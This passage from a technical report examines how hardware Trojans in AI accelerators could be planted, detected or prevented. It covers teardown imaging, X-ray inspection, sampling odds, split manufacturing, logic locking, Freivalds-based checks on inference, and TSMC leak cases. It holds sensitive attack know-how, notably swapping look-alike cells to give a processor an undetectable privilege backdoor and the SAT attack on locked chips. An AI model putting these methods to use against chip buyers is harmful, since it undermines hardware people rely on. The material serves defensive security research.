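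Chips also differ from one another because of ordinary manufacturing variation, which hides small Trojans. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) says these measurements typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the original design. In a chip with 100 billion transistors, a ten-thousandth is 10 million transistors. The larger of the two modifications that King and colleagues made to a processor had 1,341 gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 5,000 transistors, or one part in 19 million of a 100-billion-transistor chip.

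An inspector can make the test more sensitive by measuring one region of the chip at a time, because a Trojan then makes up a larger share of the reading. This would still have missed the trigger that Yang and colleagues put into a real chip if the trigger's power use stayed within the region's normal variation. A designer can also build in circuits that monitor the chip for changes, but a foundry that adds a Trojan could alter those circuits too.

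### Checks of the design file

Before manufacture, the designer can examine the netlist, a list of all the logic gates and the connections between them. But the designer may have bought parts of it from other companies and have no clean version to compare them with.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a design obeys a stated rule, such as never sending a secret key to an output. The proof covers every possible input, including the rarest ones that could trigger a Trojan. But engineers have to write the rules, and a Trojan that breaks none of them will pass. Proofs for large designs also take a great deal of computation.

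Machine-learning programs look for suspicious patterns of connections without needing such rules, and they have scored well on small circuits. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reported that 98.66% of the designs its program flagged contained Trojans, and that the program found 92.30% of the designs that did. However, the study had only 51 designs and set aside 11 of them for testing. Nine of those 11 contained Trojans, so a program that flagged every design would have been right 82% of the time. The two clean designs are too few to measure the program's false alarm rate.

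In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) tested whether such programs still work on larger chips. Researchers usually train the programs on public circuits with thousands or tens of thousands of gates, while commercial chips have tens or hundreds of millions. The team wrote software that finds rarely active parts of a large design and inserts circuits resembling Trojans. The circuits are harmless, so the team could publish them safely.

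The team then trained three existing detectors on the public circuits and ran them on seven new designs, the largest with 1.78 million nodes. One detector could not process the four largest designs. The better of the other two could locate parts of the affected circuitry but not the exact trigger, and its accuracy was between 49% and 70%. Members of the team had helped develop two of the detectors, so the team had no obvious reason to make the detectors look bad.

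Large chips are particularly hard to inspect because a trigger may be many gates away from the payload it controls, so a detector has to follow long paths through the design. This takes more memory than a computer has, but dividing the design into pieces can cut the path between the trigger and the payload.

*ADVERSARIAL* (2026), by the same three researchers, proposes a solution. Their new program first rewrites the whole design using only one kind of gate, so that circuits doing the same job look the same. It then learns which patterns of connections are common in that design and ranks every gate by how unusual its connections are. It needs no examples of Trojans to learn from.

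The largest design in the tests had 9.87 million nodes, 171 of which belonged to inserted Trojans. The top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of those 171. This is much better than the earlier detectors did, and finding a few nodes may be enough to expose a whole Trojan. But the top 10% is 987,000 nodes, and only about one in 6,400 of them belonged to a Trojan. The test designs also lacked the built-in testing circuits found in commercial chips. These circuits are rarely active and can look like Trojans, so the researchers suggest removing them before the analysis.

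The program cannot detect anything a foundry does, because it examines the design before the foundry receives it.

### Comparing a dismantled chip with its layout

An inspector can check the foundry's work by dismantling a chip and comparing its circuits with the layout file. Identifying the manufacturer from a teardown takes only a few measurements, but searching for Trojans requires checking every cell.

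*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known public test of this method. The researchers, from Germany and Belgium, worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. They used four chips that Moos had designed earlier, manufactured on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead. This created the same differences between chip and file as if a foundry had departed from the original design. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four imitated a foundry adding a logic cell where the layout has only filler, which occupies unused space. The other six imitated a foundry replacing one logic cell with another. His colleagues then searched for the changes without knowing where they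 were.

1. They removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and etching, which exposed the lowest layer, where the cells are.
2. They took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope and joined them into one image.
3. They lined up this image with the layout file and cut out a small picture of each cell.
4. Where the layout showed filler, software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in a logic cell.
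5. Everywhere else, software compared each cell with another cell that had the same label in the layout, and flagged it if the two looked different.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
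| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all of them replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of these. On the smallest chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. They expected a cleaner laboratory, better microscopes and improved software to raise the detection rate.

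The images showed only the cells, not the layers of wiring above them. An attacker who changed only the wiring or only the doping would have escaped detection. Some microscope techniques can reveal doping, but using them to get uniform images of an entire chip would be costly and difficult.

### Cells with opposite functions that look the same

The experiment did not show whether poor images caused the three misses or whether some cells look too similar to tell apart. Dorschel and colleagues, including several members of the original team, reanalysed the same images to find out.

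The researchers reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. They combined 50 examples of each cell type, which removed most of the effects of dust and blur. Their software then checked whether a cell on the chip matched a different type better than the one named in the layout.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. It raised 30 false alarms at 90 nanometres, more than 5,000 at 65, 16 at 40 and 91 at 28. Dorschel and colleagues write that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but by their own figures they fell on only two. The 65-nanometre images contained bright flaws that the software misidentified as vias. The original method worked better on those images, so the team suggests using both methods.

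All 24 replacements were found, but Moos had chosen them at random, and a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library had identical patterns of vias, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pairs, but some were nearly identical.

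Most of the look-alike cells do opposite things. An inverter, for example, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes its input on unchanged. When the team simulated swapping the cells in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs, its improved software missed a large share of the swaps. Sharper pictures of the same layer would not help, because the vias in each pair are in the same places.

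To show what an attacker could do with such cells, the team laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor, using the 28-nanometre library. Replacing two cells with their opposites made the processor treat every program as if it had full control of the machine. The team did not have the altered processor manufactured, so it relied on the existing pictures of the same cells to establish that an inspector would see no difference.

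This backdoor is invisible to the microscope but would be easy to notice in use, because it is always active. A test program would be able to read memory that the processor should protect. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a trigger would be stealthier but would need many more replaced cells.

They also propose that the designer tell the design software never to use the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The software then builds the same functions from other cells. An attacker could still insert one of the nine, but only in place of a cell that looks different. Excluding the nine types increased the area of the 28-nanometre Ibex by 0.013%, its delay by 0.047% and its power use by 0.022%.

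The designer has to take this step before manufacture, so it can't help someone inspecting a chip already on sale. It also protects only against swapped cells. Dorschel and colleagues ask foundries to give every cell type its own pattern of vias in future libraries. They expect the problem to be worse in more advanced processes, where cells have more regular layouts, but they had no images from any process newer than 28 nanometres.

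### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through a die and show all its wiring layers, so the layers don't have to be stripped away. Ordinary X-ray machines are too coarse because no available lens can focus X-rays finely enough. Ptychography works without a lens. A narrow beam hits a series of overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how each spot scatters the rays, and a computer calculates the structure that would produce those patterns. The sharpest images have come from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very intense X-rays.

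| Sample | Resolution | Width of the area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece cut out of a chip | 4 nm | Under 5 micrometres | 40 hours |
| Small region of a whole die | 19 nm | 40 micrometres | 60 hours |
| Larger region of a whole die | 500 nm | 300 micrometres | 30 hours |

All three results come from the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron near Zurich. The 4-nanometre image, published in 2024, set a world record, according to EPFL's *X-ray world record*. The researchers had to cut the sample out of a commercial 7-nanometre chip, although people often call the technique non-destructive. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one.

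The best of these results for a whole die is 19 nanometres. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) explains that the X-rays used in the experiments could penetrate only about 30 micrometres, so the researchers tilted the die and rotated it in the beam. In an early test, they put a small error into the design file for one wiring layer. When they compared the file with their image of the chip, the difference was obvious.

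Levi and Aeppli's images show a chip's metal wiring, so they would not reveal a change to the doping, which leaves the wiring as it was. Their prediction that "no flaw, failure, or fiendish trick will be able to hide" as the technique spreads therefore goes too far. The resolution of 19 nanometres is also barely enough to separate the finest wires in advanced chips, which are only tens of nanometres apart.

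The chip may not be usable afterwards either. A finished accelerator is much thicker than 30 micrometres, so an inspector would have to take the die out of its package, and strong X-rays can damage the circuits. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips, Levi, Aeppli and colleagues, 2025) described such methods as still too slow for large-scale inspection.

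Laboratories without a synchrotron get coarser images. Commercial X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument that can show features of 160 nanometres. This resolution is enough to inspect the upper wiring layers and to find an extra component in a package, but not to check individual cells.

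### How many chips to inspect

Because thorough inspection usually destroys the chip, an inspector can examine only a sample. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest randomly sampling about one in every 1,000 finished devices. Their proposal concerns security processors that would let rival countries check how AI chips are used. Inspectors would test every sampled device extensively but might photograph only some in detail.

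If an inspector examines each chip with probability *p*, a single altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* altered chips in a shipment escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of inspecting at least one altered chip = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie print this formula but mislabel it as the chance that the sample contains none of the altered chips. They then use it correctly to calculate a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000. The results below assume that one chip in 1,000 is inspected.

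| Altered chips in the shipment | Inspection always finds the change | Inspection misses it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

The last column allows for inspections that miss a change. If an inspection misses the change with probability *m*, the inspector finds a given altered chip with probability *p*(1 − *m*), and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *m*))ⁿ. Puschner and colleagues missed three of the six replaced cells on their 28-nanometre chip, which suggests that *m* is one-half, though six cells are too few for a reliable estimate.

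This formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. Dust might hide a Trojan on one chip and not on the next, but two cells with identical vias look the same as each other on every chip. For a Trojan made from such cells, *m* is 1, and the chance of detection is zero however many chips the inspector photographs.

Sampling works best against an attacker who altered the masks, since every chip made from them has the same change and one good inspection could reveal it. It works badly against someone who altered a few chips for a particular customer. If ten chips in a shipment were altered, the inspector would have to examine, and probably destroy, 26% of the shipment to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of them.

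The sample must also be random, because a manufacturer that could choose or predict which chips went to the laboratory could send unaltered ones. Aarne and Petrie recommend also assigning finished devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not direct an altered batch to a chosen buyer.

### The size of an accelerator

Nobody has published a complete search of this kind on an AI accelerator. The 28-nanometre chip in Puschner and colleagues' experiment covered less than one square millimetre. Each of the two processor dies in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU covers roughly 800 square millimetres and has about 104 billion transistors, made on a 4-nanometre-class process.

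At the speed of that experiment, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to photograph 800 square millimetres. The pictures would also need to be sharper. If the details are a third as wide, the microscope must record nine times as many points, which would take about 31 years. A laboratory could shorten this by using many microscopes or faster ones. However, these figures cover only the layer of cells, and checking the wiring would mean stripping and photographing more than a dozen further layers.

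X-ray imaging would be even slower. A synchrotron that takes 60 hours to image a region 40 micrometres wide would need roughly 4,000 years to image the whole die at a resolution of 19 nanometres. Levi and Aeppli expect better X-ray sources and optics to eventually provide 10,000 times as many X-rays. If imaging speed rose in proportion, imaging the die would take about five months.

There would also be more false alarms. If half the transistors on one Blackwell die are in ordinary logic cells with four transistors each, the die has 13 billion of these cells. Dorschel and colleagues' software raised 91 false alarms among about 1.5 million cells at 28 nanometres. At the same rate, it would raise about 800,000 on the Blackwell die. An analyst who spent a minute on each would need more than six years of full-time work.

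The inspector also needs the layout file to compare with the images. Nvidia has it, but a Chinese customer or an American regulator normally doesn't. Nvidia would be reluctant to hand over its most valuable design. Without the file, an inspector could compare one accelerator with another, which might expose a single altered chip but not a Trojan present in all of them.

Photographing only the most sensitive circuits would be more practical. If the root of trust takes up one square millimetre, a single microscope could photograph its cells in about two weeks, even at the higher resolution. The inspector would have to know where the root of trust is on the die, and would learn nothing about the other 799 square millimetres.

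## Designs that limit what an untrusted factory can do

Since inspection can miss a Trojan, some researchers have looked for designs that stay safe even if the foundry is dishonest. A modest example is a design that excludes look-alike cells. More ambitious designs hide part of the circuit from the foundry or check the chip's outputs as it runs.

### Splitting a chip between two fabs

A fab makes the transistors first and then adds the wiring, layer by layer. In split manufacturing, an advanced fab that the designer does not trust makes the transistors and the lower layers of wiring, and a trusted fab adds the upper layers. The trusted fab can be older because the upper wires are thicker.

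1. The designer finishes the layout and chooses a wiring layer at which to cut it.
2. The untrusted fab receives only the lower part, and makes the transistors and the lowest wires.
3. The trusted fab takes the half-finished wafers, lines up its machines with the existing wires and adds the upper layers.
4. Trusted companies package and test the chips.

In split manufacturing, the untrusted fab sees a "sea of largely unconnected gates" (*Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property*, 2019), so its staff would struggle to find the right place for a Trojan. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that test chips made this way had almost no faults and a performance overhead of about 5%.

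A lower cut hides more of the design but makes the chip harder to manufacture. Memory blocks typically use four or five wiring layers, so a cut below those layers requires redesigning the blocks. The trusted fab's wires must also be fine enough to connect to those underneath, and an old fab cannot make wires as fine as the lowest ones on a leading-edge chip.

An attacker can also use the layout to guess the hidden wiring. Design software places connected cells close together to keep wires short, so each loose end is likely to connect to one nearby. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) describes a more advanced version of this attack that defeated most of the protections proposed until then. Perez and Pagliarini found that published results vary widely, with some teams claiming to recover almost the whole circuit and others very little of it.

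Split manufacturing also depends on the foundry never getting a finished chip. That may be realistic for a military chip with a few trusted users, but anyone at a foundry could buy a commercial GPU, take it apart to see the upper wiring and use what they learned on the next batch. Perez and Pagliarini noted in 2020 that split manufacturing was not part of the normal supply chain, and no maker of leading-edge accelerators appears to have adopted it since.

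Newer proposals move the split to the interposer, the shared layer of fine wiring under an accelerator's dies. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes having a trusted fab make the interposer, so the foundries don't see how the dies they make are connected. The interposer could also contain circuits that police traffic between dies, and a domestic fab could make the interposer on an older process, according to *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026). This approach would suit accelerators better because they already use interposers. But TSMC would still have the complete layout of each processor die, including the root of trust.

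A foundry with honest owners could use a simpler defense against dishonest employees. In *Fab Forensics*, Bloom, Narahari and Simha propose that secure hardware in the foundry's computers log every edit to a layout file, send the log to the designer and have a fingerprint of the log printed on the chips.

### Locking a chip with a key

Logic locking is mainly a defence against foundries that copy a design or sell surplus chips. The designer adds "key gates" at many points in the circuit. Each takes one bit of a secret key and passes its signal on correctly only if that bit is right. The foundry makes the chips without knowing the key, and the designer or a trusted company loads the key into each chip afterwards. A 128-bit key has far too many possible values to try one by one, and it needs as few as 128 extra gates, a negligible number in an accelerator.

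The SAT attack can find a correct key without trying every possible one. Software looks for an input that would produce different outputs under two possible keys. The attacker feeds that input to a working chip, and the software discards every key that would give a different output from the chip's. This repeats until only correct keys remain. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022) says the attack can recover even a large key in a few hours.

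The attacker needs the circuit's list of gates, a working chip and access to the built-in test circuits that set and read the chip's internal state. A foundry can work out the gates from the layout and buy a working chip, so the designer's best hope is to block access to the test circuits. Ahmed and colleagues note that changing the lock to garble more of the outputs hides the circuit's function better, but may also help the attacker's software eliminate wrong keys faster.

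Locking gives weaker protection against Trojans, because a foundry can alter parts of the chip that the key doesn't affect. No maker of leading-edge accelerators has publicly said that it locks its chips this way.

### Comparing duplicate chips

A buyer could have two foundries make the same chip, give both chips the same work and have a trusted processor compare the results. A third chip would allow a majority vote, so work could continue after a disagreement. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) point out in *Verifiable ASICs* that the comparison gives no assurance if the foundries collude, which they considered a real possibility because so few companies make advanced chips. The comparison would also miss a Trojan added to the design before it reached either foundry, because both chips would give the same wrong answer.

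Checking every task doubles the number of chips needed, and the designer has to adapt the layout to each foundry's process. Repeating a random sample of tasks requires fewer chips but, like inspecting a sample of chips, works badly against rare tampering. If the buyer repeats 1% of tasks, a Trojan that corrupts a single important answer would go undetected 99% of the time.

The two chips must also give the same result when nothing is wrong, which is not guaranteed for AI work. Accelerators round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits calculates (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000 but 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites an experiment that ran 87,840 models on several companies' processors. The results differed from those on an Nvidia H200 for 0.2% of models on AMD's MI300X and 5.1% on Huawei's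 Ascend 910B, partly because of faulty software.

Two chips made from the same circuit description should produce identical results if they do every step in the same order. But enforcing a fixed order can slow them down. Veit cites a measurement on Nvidia's H800 in which it reduced the speed of one common training step by up to 37.9%. The alternative is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate error limit for each kind of operation so that a buyer can compare results from different hardware.

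### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

Wahby and colleagues proposed a way to use an advanced foundry without trusting it or paying for a duplicate. The untrusted foundry makes a fast chip that must prove that each of its results is correct, and a trusted but outdated fab makes a slow chip that checks the proofs. During each proof, the slow chip sends the fast chip a series of challenges and checks that the responses are consistent.

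1. The designer writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications.
2. The fast chip does the computation and returns an answer.
3. The slow chip asks about a random combination of the values in the last layer. The reply turns the claim about that layer into a claim about the layer before it.
4. They repeat this, layer by layer, until they reach the inputs. The slow chip has these and can check the final claim itself.

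A wrong answer would pass only if the random questions happened to miss the inconsistency. By the team's formula, the chance of that is below one in a quadrillion for 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, using whole numbers of up to 61 bits. This holds however the foundry has altered the fast chip, provided the chip can't obtain the questions in advance.

The proofs add a large overhead. Wahby and colleagues compared their system with having the trusted fab make one chip that did all the work. They assumed a 350-nanometre process for the trusted fab and a 7-nanometre process for the untrusted one, and estimated the resources needed from circuit designs and simulations, without making either chip. Their system outperformed the trusted chip alone only when the trusted fab's technology was more than a decade behind and the computation involved tens of thousands of operations. It was two to three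 times better on a large mathematical transform used in signal processing, and about twice as good on a cryptographic calculation. It still needed orders of magnitude more resources than using the untrusted fab's chip without checking its work. In the largest transform they estimated in detail, the trusted fab's slower chip used about 99% of the energy.

A trusted party also has to prepare fresh secret data in advance for the slow chip's queries. At 10,000 computations a second, the data on a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day.

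Newer proof systems run on ordinary GPUs and can handle language models. According to figures cited in *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi et al., 2026), Anthropic's FlashProve took 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token (a word or piece of a word) from a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof involving a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only about 10 milliseconds to check a proof of that size. A modest trusted processor could manage such a check, but the GPU would spend far longer on proofs than on useful work.

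### Freivalds' test

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product that is much faster than computing it. Suppose an accelerator returns *C* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*.

1. A trusted checker picks a random vector *r*, a list of *n* entries that are each 0 or 1.
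2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, then *A* by the result, which gives *A*(*Br*).
3. It multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. It rejects *C* if *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (0, 1), then *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) and *Cr* is (22, 51), which exposes the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. The checker catches it whenever the second entry of *r* is 1, which is half the time.

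A wrong product never passes more often than that. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short proof. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*, and suppose the entry of *D* in row *j* and column *k* is not zero. Changing the *k*th entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the *j*th entry of *Dr*, whatever the other entries of *r* are. The wrong product passes only if the *j*th entry of *Dr* is zero, so it passes for at most one of the two values.

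Each further round with a new *r* at least halves the chance of missing an error, so after 20 rounds that chance is less than one in a million. Each round takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or 3*n*² multiplications of single numbers. For *n* = 8,192, 20 rounds take about 4 billion of these, compared with 550 billion for computing the product the standard way.

The saving in time is smaller than this suggests, because the test spends much of its time fetching data. By the same count, ten rounds at this size should add about 0.4% to the work, but Veit measured 2.5% on an H100, and 0.48% for matrices four times as wide. In these measurements, the GPU checked itself, which can find accidental faults but not a Trojan that also falsifies the check. To protect against a dishonest foundry, the test has to run on a chip made by a different one.

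The vector must also stay secret until the accelerator has delivered its answer. An older checksum method in effect always uses a vector of ones. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) shows that this method misses a swap of two columns of *C* because the row totals stay the same. A Trojan that knew *r* could similarly choose errors that cancel out. The protocol in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore freezes the result before it draws the vector.

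### What rounding does to the test

The test assumes exact arithmetic, but accelerators usually work with 16 or fewer bits per number. Because of rounding, *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when the accelerator makes no mistake. The checker has to allow some difference, and an error smaller than this tolerance can pass. In Veit's tests, the checker never detected an error confined to one entry if it was half the tolerance or less, and always detected one that was 1.5 times the tolerance or more.

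Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the problem for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The usual formula for the tolerance breaks down at this precision, so Khosla set the tolerance from 20,000 correct products instead, aiming for one false alarm per million. Khosla then changed single bits in the results and tested whether a checksum with a vector of ones caught the changes. The checksum caught 304 of 400 changes to the bits that set a number's scale, but none of 600 changes to the lowest-value bits.

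Ji and colleagues draw the entries of *r* from a normal distribution instead of using 0s and 1s, so the chance of missing an error depends on the error's size. By their formula, an error as large as the tolerance could pass a round up to 68% of the time, while one 100 times larger would pass less than 1% of the time.

Language models usually tolerate small random errors, but a Trojan could introduce many small, undetected errors in the same direction, and these could add up.

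### Checks on language models

In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the normal-distribution version to check an Nvidia H20, the chip at the centre of Beijing's complaint. A protected section of an Intel processor verified the GPU's work on attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, the system produced its first token 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than the protected section could alone. By the team's figures, the GPU can do about 120 times as many calculations per second as a typical server processor, so checking its work this way loses most of its speed advantage.

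Much of the loss comes from moving data. The connection to the GPU in the test machine carried about 15 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one 8,192 × 8,192 result in 16-bit numbers would take 9 milliseconds to reach the checker, while an H200 could compute it in about one millisecond. The scheme also relies on Intel's protected memory to hide the random vectors, and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can extract secrets from that memory.

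Merbaum and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by converting each model's weights and inputs to whole numbers, so the products they check are exact. This changed perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%. They also had to change the test, because a model that generates one token at a time mostly multiplies a matrix by a single vector, and an ordinary Freivalds check of that takes as long as the multiplication itself. Their system, Maverick, therefore processes each weight matrix once in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads any wrong entry in a result over many positions, so the checker needs to look at only a few random ones.

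A laptop produced 7 to 15 checked tokens a second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, which it could not have run alone. A remote server did the multiplications, and the laptop did the remaining steps. The laptop acts as the trusted chip here, so the result is only as reliable as the laptop's processor.

Maverick needs public weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) explains that an outside inspector could not use Freivalds' test on a company's secret model without seeing the matrices or getting some other proof about them. A company checking its own accelerators would not have this problem.

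### Leaks and shutdowns

An accelerator could pass all these checks and still send out a secret key through its power use. Wahby and colleagues assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one, and suggest separate power supplies and shielding. This isolation would be hard to arrange in a data centre, where thousands of GPUs exchange data directly. Passing that data through a chip made on an old process would slow them all down.

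It may be easier to hide the data from the accelerator. In Maverick's private mode, the user adds a random-looking mask to the input before sending it. The server multiplies the masked input by the model's weights, and the user subtracts the mask's effect from the result. A Trojan in the server's GPU could access only masked numbers. Each multiplication requires its own exchange of messages, so this works well only over a very fast connection. *Propelling Innovation to Defeat Data-Leakage Hardware Trojans* (2024) applies a similar idea inside a chip, where circuits from a trusted fab randomise the data before the untrusted part handles it. The main drawback of this design is the chip area taken up by extra copies of the untrusted circuit.

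None of these methods can make a chip keep working. Chen and colleagues exclude deliberate refusals of service from their analysis, and Wahby and colleagues say only that the trusted chip may need a fail-safe for when the untrusted chip stops responding. Spare accelerators from a second foundry would let a data centre continue at reduced capacity, provided that a command that stopped the first foundry's chips did not stop the spares too.

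## American reliance on TSMC and the trusted-supplier programmes

American companies depend almost entirely on TSMC to make the most advanced accelerators, so a data centre may be unable to buy spares from a second foundry. This dependence exposes the companies to three risks.

- *Sabotage*: someone alters the chips. Buyers may not notice, even after installing thousands of them.
- *Leakage*: someone copies a customer's design or TSMC's manufacturing secrets. The chips still work properly, but nobody can take the knowledge back.
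- *Loss of supply*: war, a blockade or political pressure stops deliveries. Buyers notice immediately, but the chips they already own keep working.

These risks need different remedies. A fab in Arizona could keep producing during a blockade of Taiwan, but a dishonest employee could copy a design there as easily as at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu.

### Leaks from TSMC

Nobody has publicly shown that TSMC or its staff sabotaged a customer's chip. Leaks, however, have led to several court cases.

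The best-documented case involves TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) describes how Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. From the second half of 2023, Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential material, some of it about etching machines for the 2-nanometre process. Tokyo Electron could use this material to improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities in July 2025, at least 18 months after the first requests.

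In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years. It also fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) in the first such case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. In July, Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen and one of the other engineers, according to CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026).

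The judge found that Chen mainly wanted to improve his own performance at work, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found that the company organised the leak. So TSMC lost some of its most valuable secrets without any foreign government trying to steal them.

In another case, prosecutors do allege a link to the Chinese state. Hsieh and Kao (2026), in *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*, report that a former deputy manager was indicted for copying 21 documents. He allegedly planned to use them to impress investors in a new Chinese company that would analyse chip materials. Prosecutors say the man who recruited him was working for an office of the Chinese military. They also say TSMC discovered the copying and recovered every document before any technology reached China.

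TSMC has also accused Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who joined Intel in 2025, of obtaining information on its 2-nanometre process and that process's successor, A14, before he retired from TSMC (TechNode, *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel*, 2025). Intel denied the accusations.

All these cases concern TSMC's manufacturing methods, not its customers' designs, which is somewhat reassuring for Nvidia. They are only weak evidence about sabotage, because photographing a document is far easier than altering a mask. But they show that an insider can evade TSMC's internal controls for a long time.

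### Taiwan's controls on ownership, exports and tools

Chinese companies can also gain Taiwan's expertise by hiring its engineers through firms that conceal who owns them. In March 2025, for example, Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary and recruit staff. Hale (2026), in *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*, reported 166 cases under investigation. That number depends on how hard investigators are looking as well as how common the practice is. Hidden ownership can also mislead a foundry about who its customers are, as the Sophgo affair suggests.

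Taiwan has been slower to punish people who send finished chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan weighs criminal ban on AI chip exports to all of China* described a proposal, discussed in trade talks with the United States, to restrict sales of powerful AI chips to all Chinese customers instead of only blacklisted ones such as Huawei. The change would let prosecutors treat smuggling itself as a crime for the first time. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers to China, including one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to the Associated Press's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

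Taiwan News, citing Nikkei Asia, reported in August 2025 that TSMC would also exclude Chinese machines from its newest production lines, the 2-nanometre lines in Taiwan and Arizona. According to TrendForce, its earlier advanced lines had included etching machines from AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, and systems from Mattson, a formerly American company under Chinese ownership since 2016. TSMC was also reviewing its materials.

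The reason was apparently the Chip EQUIP Act, a bill proposed by American senators that would bar companies receiving federal chip subsidies from buying Chinese tools. Neither account mentions any sign that a Chinese machine had tampered with a wafer. The change doesn't cover Nvidia's Rubin, whose dies are made on TSMC's older 5- and 3-nanometre processes.

### War, blockade and coercion

In December 2025 Chinese forces surrounded Taiwan in an exercise that included a practice blockade of its main ports. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. It generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply of the fuel. A long blockade could therefore shut TSMC's fabs without damaging them.

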